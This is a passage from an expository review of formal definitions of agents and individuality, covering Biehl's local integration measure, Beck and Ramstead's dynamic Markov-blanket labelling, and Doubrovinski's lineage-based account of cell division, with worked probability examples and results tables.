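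Demski later withdrew his endorsement of the argument in reply to the commenter who proposed the looser definition of a blanket. Under that definition, a blanket can consist of quantities such as the temperature of an agent's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski agreed that he had made an unnecessary assumption, but he noted that such quantities may not fit neatly into a causal model, which makes them harder to treat as the agent's inputs and outputs. He also remarked that one can know that these quantities form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. So an agent may well have a Markov blanket, but someone still has to find the agent before they can measure the blanket.

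### Biehl's patterns in space and time

Biehl starts with *spatiotemporal patterns* instead of treating an agent as a set of variables. A pattern specifies the values of chosen variables at chosen times, for example "square 1 occupied at the start and square 2 occupied one step later". He argues that a definition must not rule out anything that known agents do. Gliders and other lifelike structures extend over space and time and pass from one set of cells to another. They also occupy different cells in different histories, which a fixed set of variables cannot do.

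Some patterns are just arbitrary collections, so Biehl looks for those in which every part makes the other parts more probable. His motivation is that parts of organisms are much rarer on their own than as parts of whole organisms. For a pattern $x$ divided into parts $x_b$ by a partition $\pi$, the *specific local integration* is

$$\text{SLI}_\pi(x) = \log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}$$

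This is positive if the whole pattern is more probable than it would be if its parts occurred independently. The *complete local integration* is the lowest value over all partitions into two or more parts. If that value is positive, Biehl calls the pattern an entity.

If the token starts on a random square, the pattern in which it visits squares 1, 2 and 3 in turn has probability $\tfrac18\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac1{32}$. There are four ways to divide this pattern.

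| Partition of the path | Product of the parts' probabilities | Specific local integration |
|---|---|---|
| Each position separate | 1/512 | 4 bits |
| First position; second and third | 1/128 | 2 bits |
| First and second positions; third | 1/128 | 2 bits |
| Second position; first and third | 1/256 | 3 bits |

The lowest value is 2 bits, so the path is an entity. If the token turns back and visits squares 1, 2 and 1, that path is also an entity with 2 bits. The definition therefore applies to the token's path whichever way it goes, which a fixed boundary cannot do. It also excludes unrelated things, such as a lamp elsewhere that flashes at random. The path combined with "lamp on" has a value of zero, because separating the lamp from the path makes no difference.

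However, the definition counts too many patterns as entities. The pattern "square 1 occupied and square 2 empty" at a single moment scores $\log_2(8/7)$, or 0.19 bits, only because the token can't be in two places at once. One history can therefore contain many overlapping entities, and Biehl has no final rule for choosing among them. He also acknowledges that some of the entities he finds are counterintuitive and that a soap bubble would qualify even though it isn't an agent.

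To get from entities to agents, he defines action and perception. An entity acts at a given time if another entity could exist in the same surroundings at that time but continue differently, so that no one could predict from the surroundings which continuation will follow. By this definition the token acts whenever it moves, since it could have gone the other way. Unpredictability from outside is therefore enough for action, a much weaker condition than Barandiaran and his co-authors' requirement that an agent modulate its coupling to the environment.

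To define perception, Biehl compares entities that share the same past and groups their possible surroundings by how likely they make each thing the entity could do next. If the token usually goes right when the lamp is on and left when it is off, "on" and "off" are different perceptions. The grouping is unique only if two entities with the same past can never occur in the same history. Biehl's own entities break this condition, and in his example, two ways of choosing which entities to compare led to slightly different results.

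Biehl calculated entities only for systems of two variables over three time steps, and says large systems would require substantial approximations. He leaves open whether gliders are entities by his definition. He does not define goals, so his account has no equivalent of normativity.

### Blankets with changing labels

Beck and Ramstead keep Markov blankets but let an element's role change. Their algorithm fits hidden variables with a blanket structure to the data. It labels each observed element, such as a point along a fuse, as part of an object's environment, boundary or interior. A label can change from environment to boundary, or from boundary to interior, but it cannot skip the boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and the hidden variables, and it favours simple descriptions of the whole system. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each of four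 simulated systems and reported the best-fitting run for each.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls that pass on momentum) | Usually, whichever balls were swinging formed the object |
| Burning fuse | The flame was the object, with a boundary in front of it and behind it |
| Lorenz attractor (a point that switches chaotically between two loops) | The point was the object near one loop and the environment near the other |
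| Particles that assemble into a cell-like shape | Five objects, including two stages of a membrane and two of a nucleus |

The fuse is the clearest success, because the algorithm followed the flame through changing material and stopped finding it when it went out. In some runs it labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but those solutions fitted less well. The algorithm also improved on fixed labels for Newton's cradle, where an earlier static method had always centred the object on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved.

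The labels depend on what something is currently doing, so they don't always match what we mean by its identity. The simulated membrane received a new object label when it developed rotating, flagella-like structures, and the nucleus received one when it tightened. A biologist following one organism as it grew would want the label to stay the same. In the cradle, the balls that swing on the left count as the same object as those on the right, although they are different balls.

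Beck and Ramstead say that the labels are useful for compression and prediction but have no special metaphysical significance. They warn that the version they tested is unreliable for prediction. That version treats nonlinear effects as noise, and its labels soon become equally probable without new data.

The method finds objects but does not test which of them are agents. It labels a swinging ball and a flame the same way, although the ball does nothing to maintain itself. It could still provide candidates for such a test, because it can follow something that moves and changes its material without anyone first deciding what that thing is.

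### Division and descent

A theory of identity needs an account of what happens to the original individual when a growing cell divides. Biehl would treat the dividing cell as a single entity that comes to occupy two separate places. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, describes division as one individual becoming two. According to the preprint, the AI model Claude formulated the definitions and proofs and wrote the text under his direction.

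In this account, a *lineage* is a series of regions, one for each time step. The contents of neighbouring regions must determine each other to within a few bits, so everything can eventually change as long as it changes gradually. A drifting window of empty space can also meet this condition, so the account also requires that most changes made to an earlier region be recoverable from every later one. Two lineages belong to the same individual as long as such changes can pass from one to the other.

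Doubrovinski applies this to a grid in which a cell turns on if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are on, and off otherwise. After four steps, any pattern in a four-by-four square has produced four exact copies of itself, one in each direction. Comparing their contents doesn't distinguish the copies, but a change to one no longer reaches the regions that carry the others outwards, so they are four individuals descended from one.

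This explains how identical things can be distinct, but it doesn't show that the original pattern reproduced itself, because the rule copies every pattern in the same way, even a random scatter of cells. Doubrovinski acknowledges that lineages alone cannot show whether a parent built its offspring or the laws of its universe did, and that finding out would require intervening on the parent's internal structure. Biologists can intervene this way on a bacterium by disabling the enzymes that copy its DNA.
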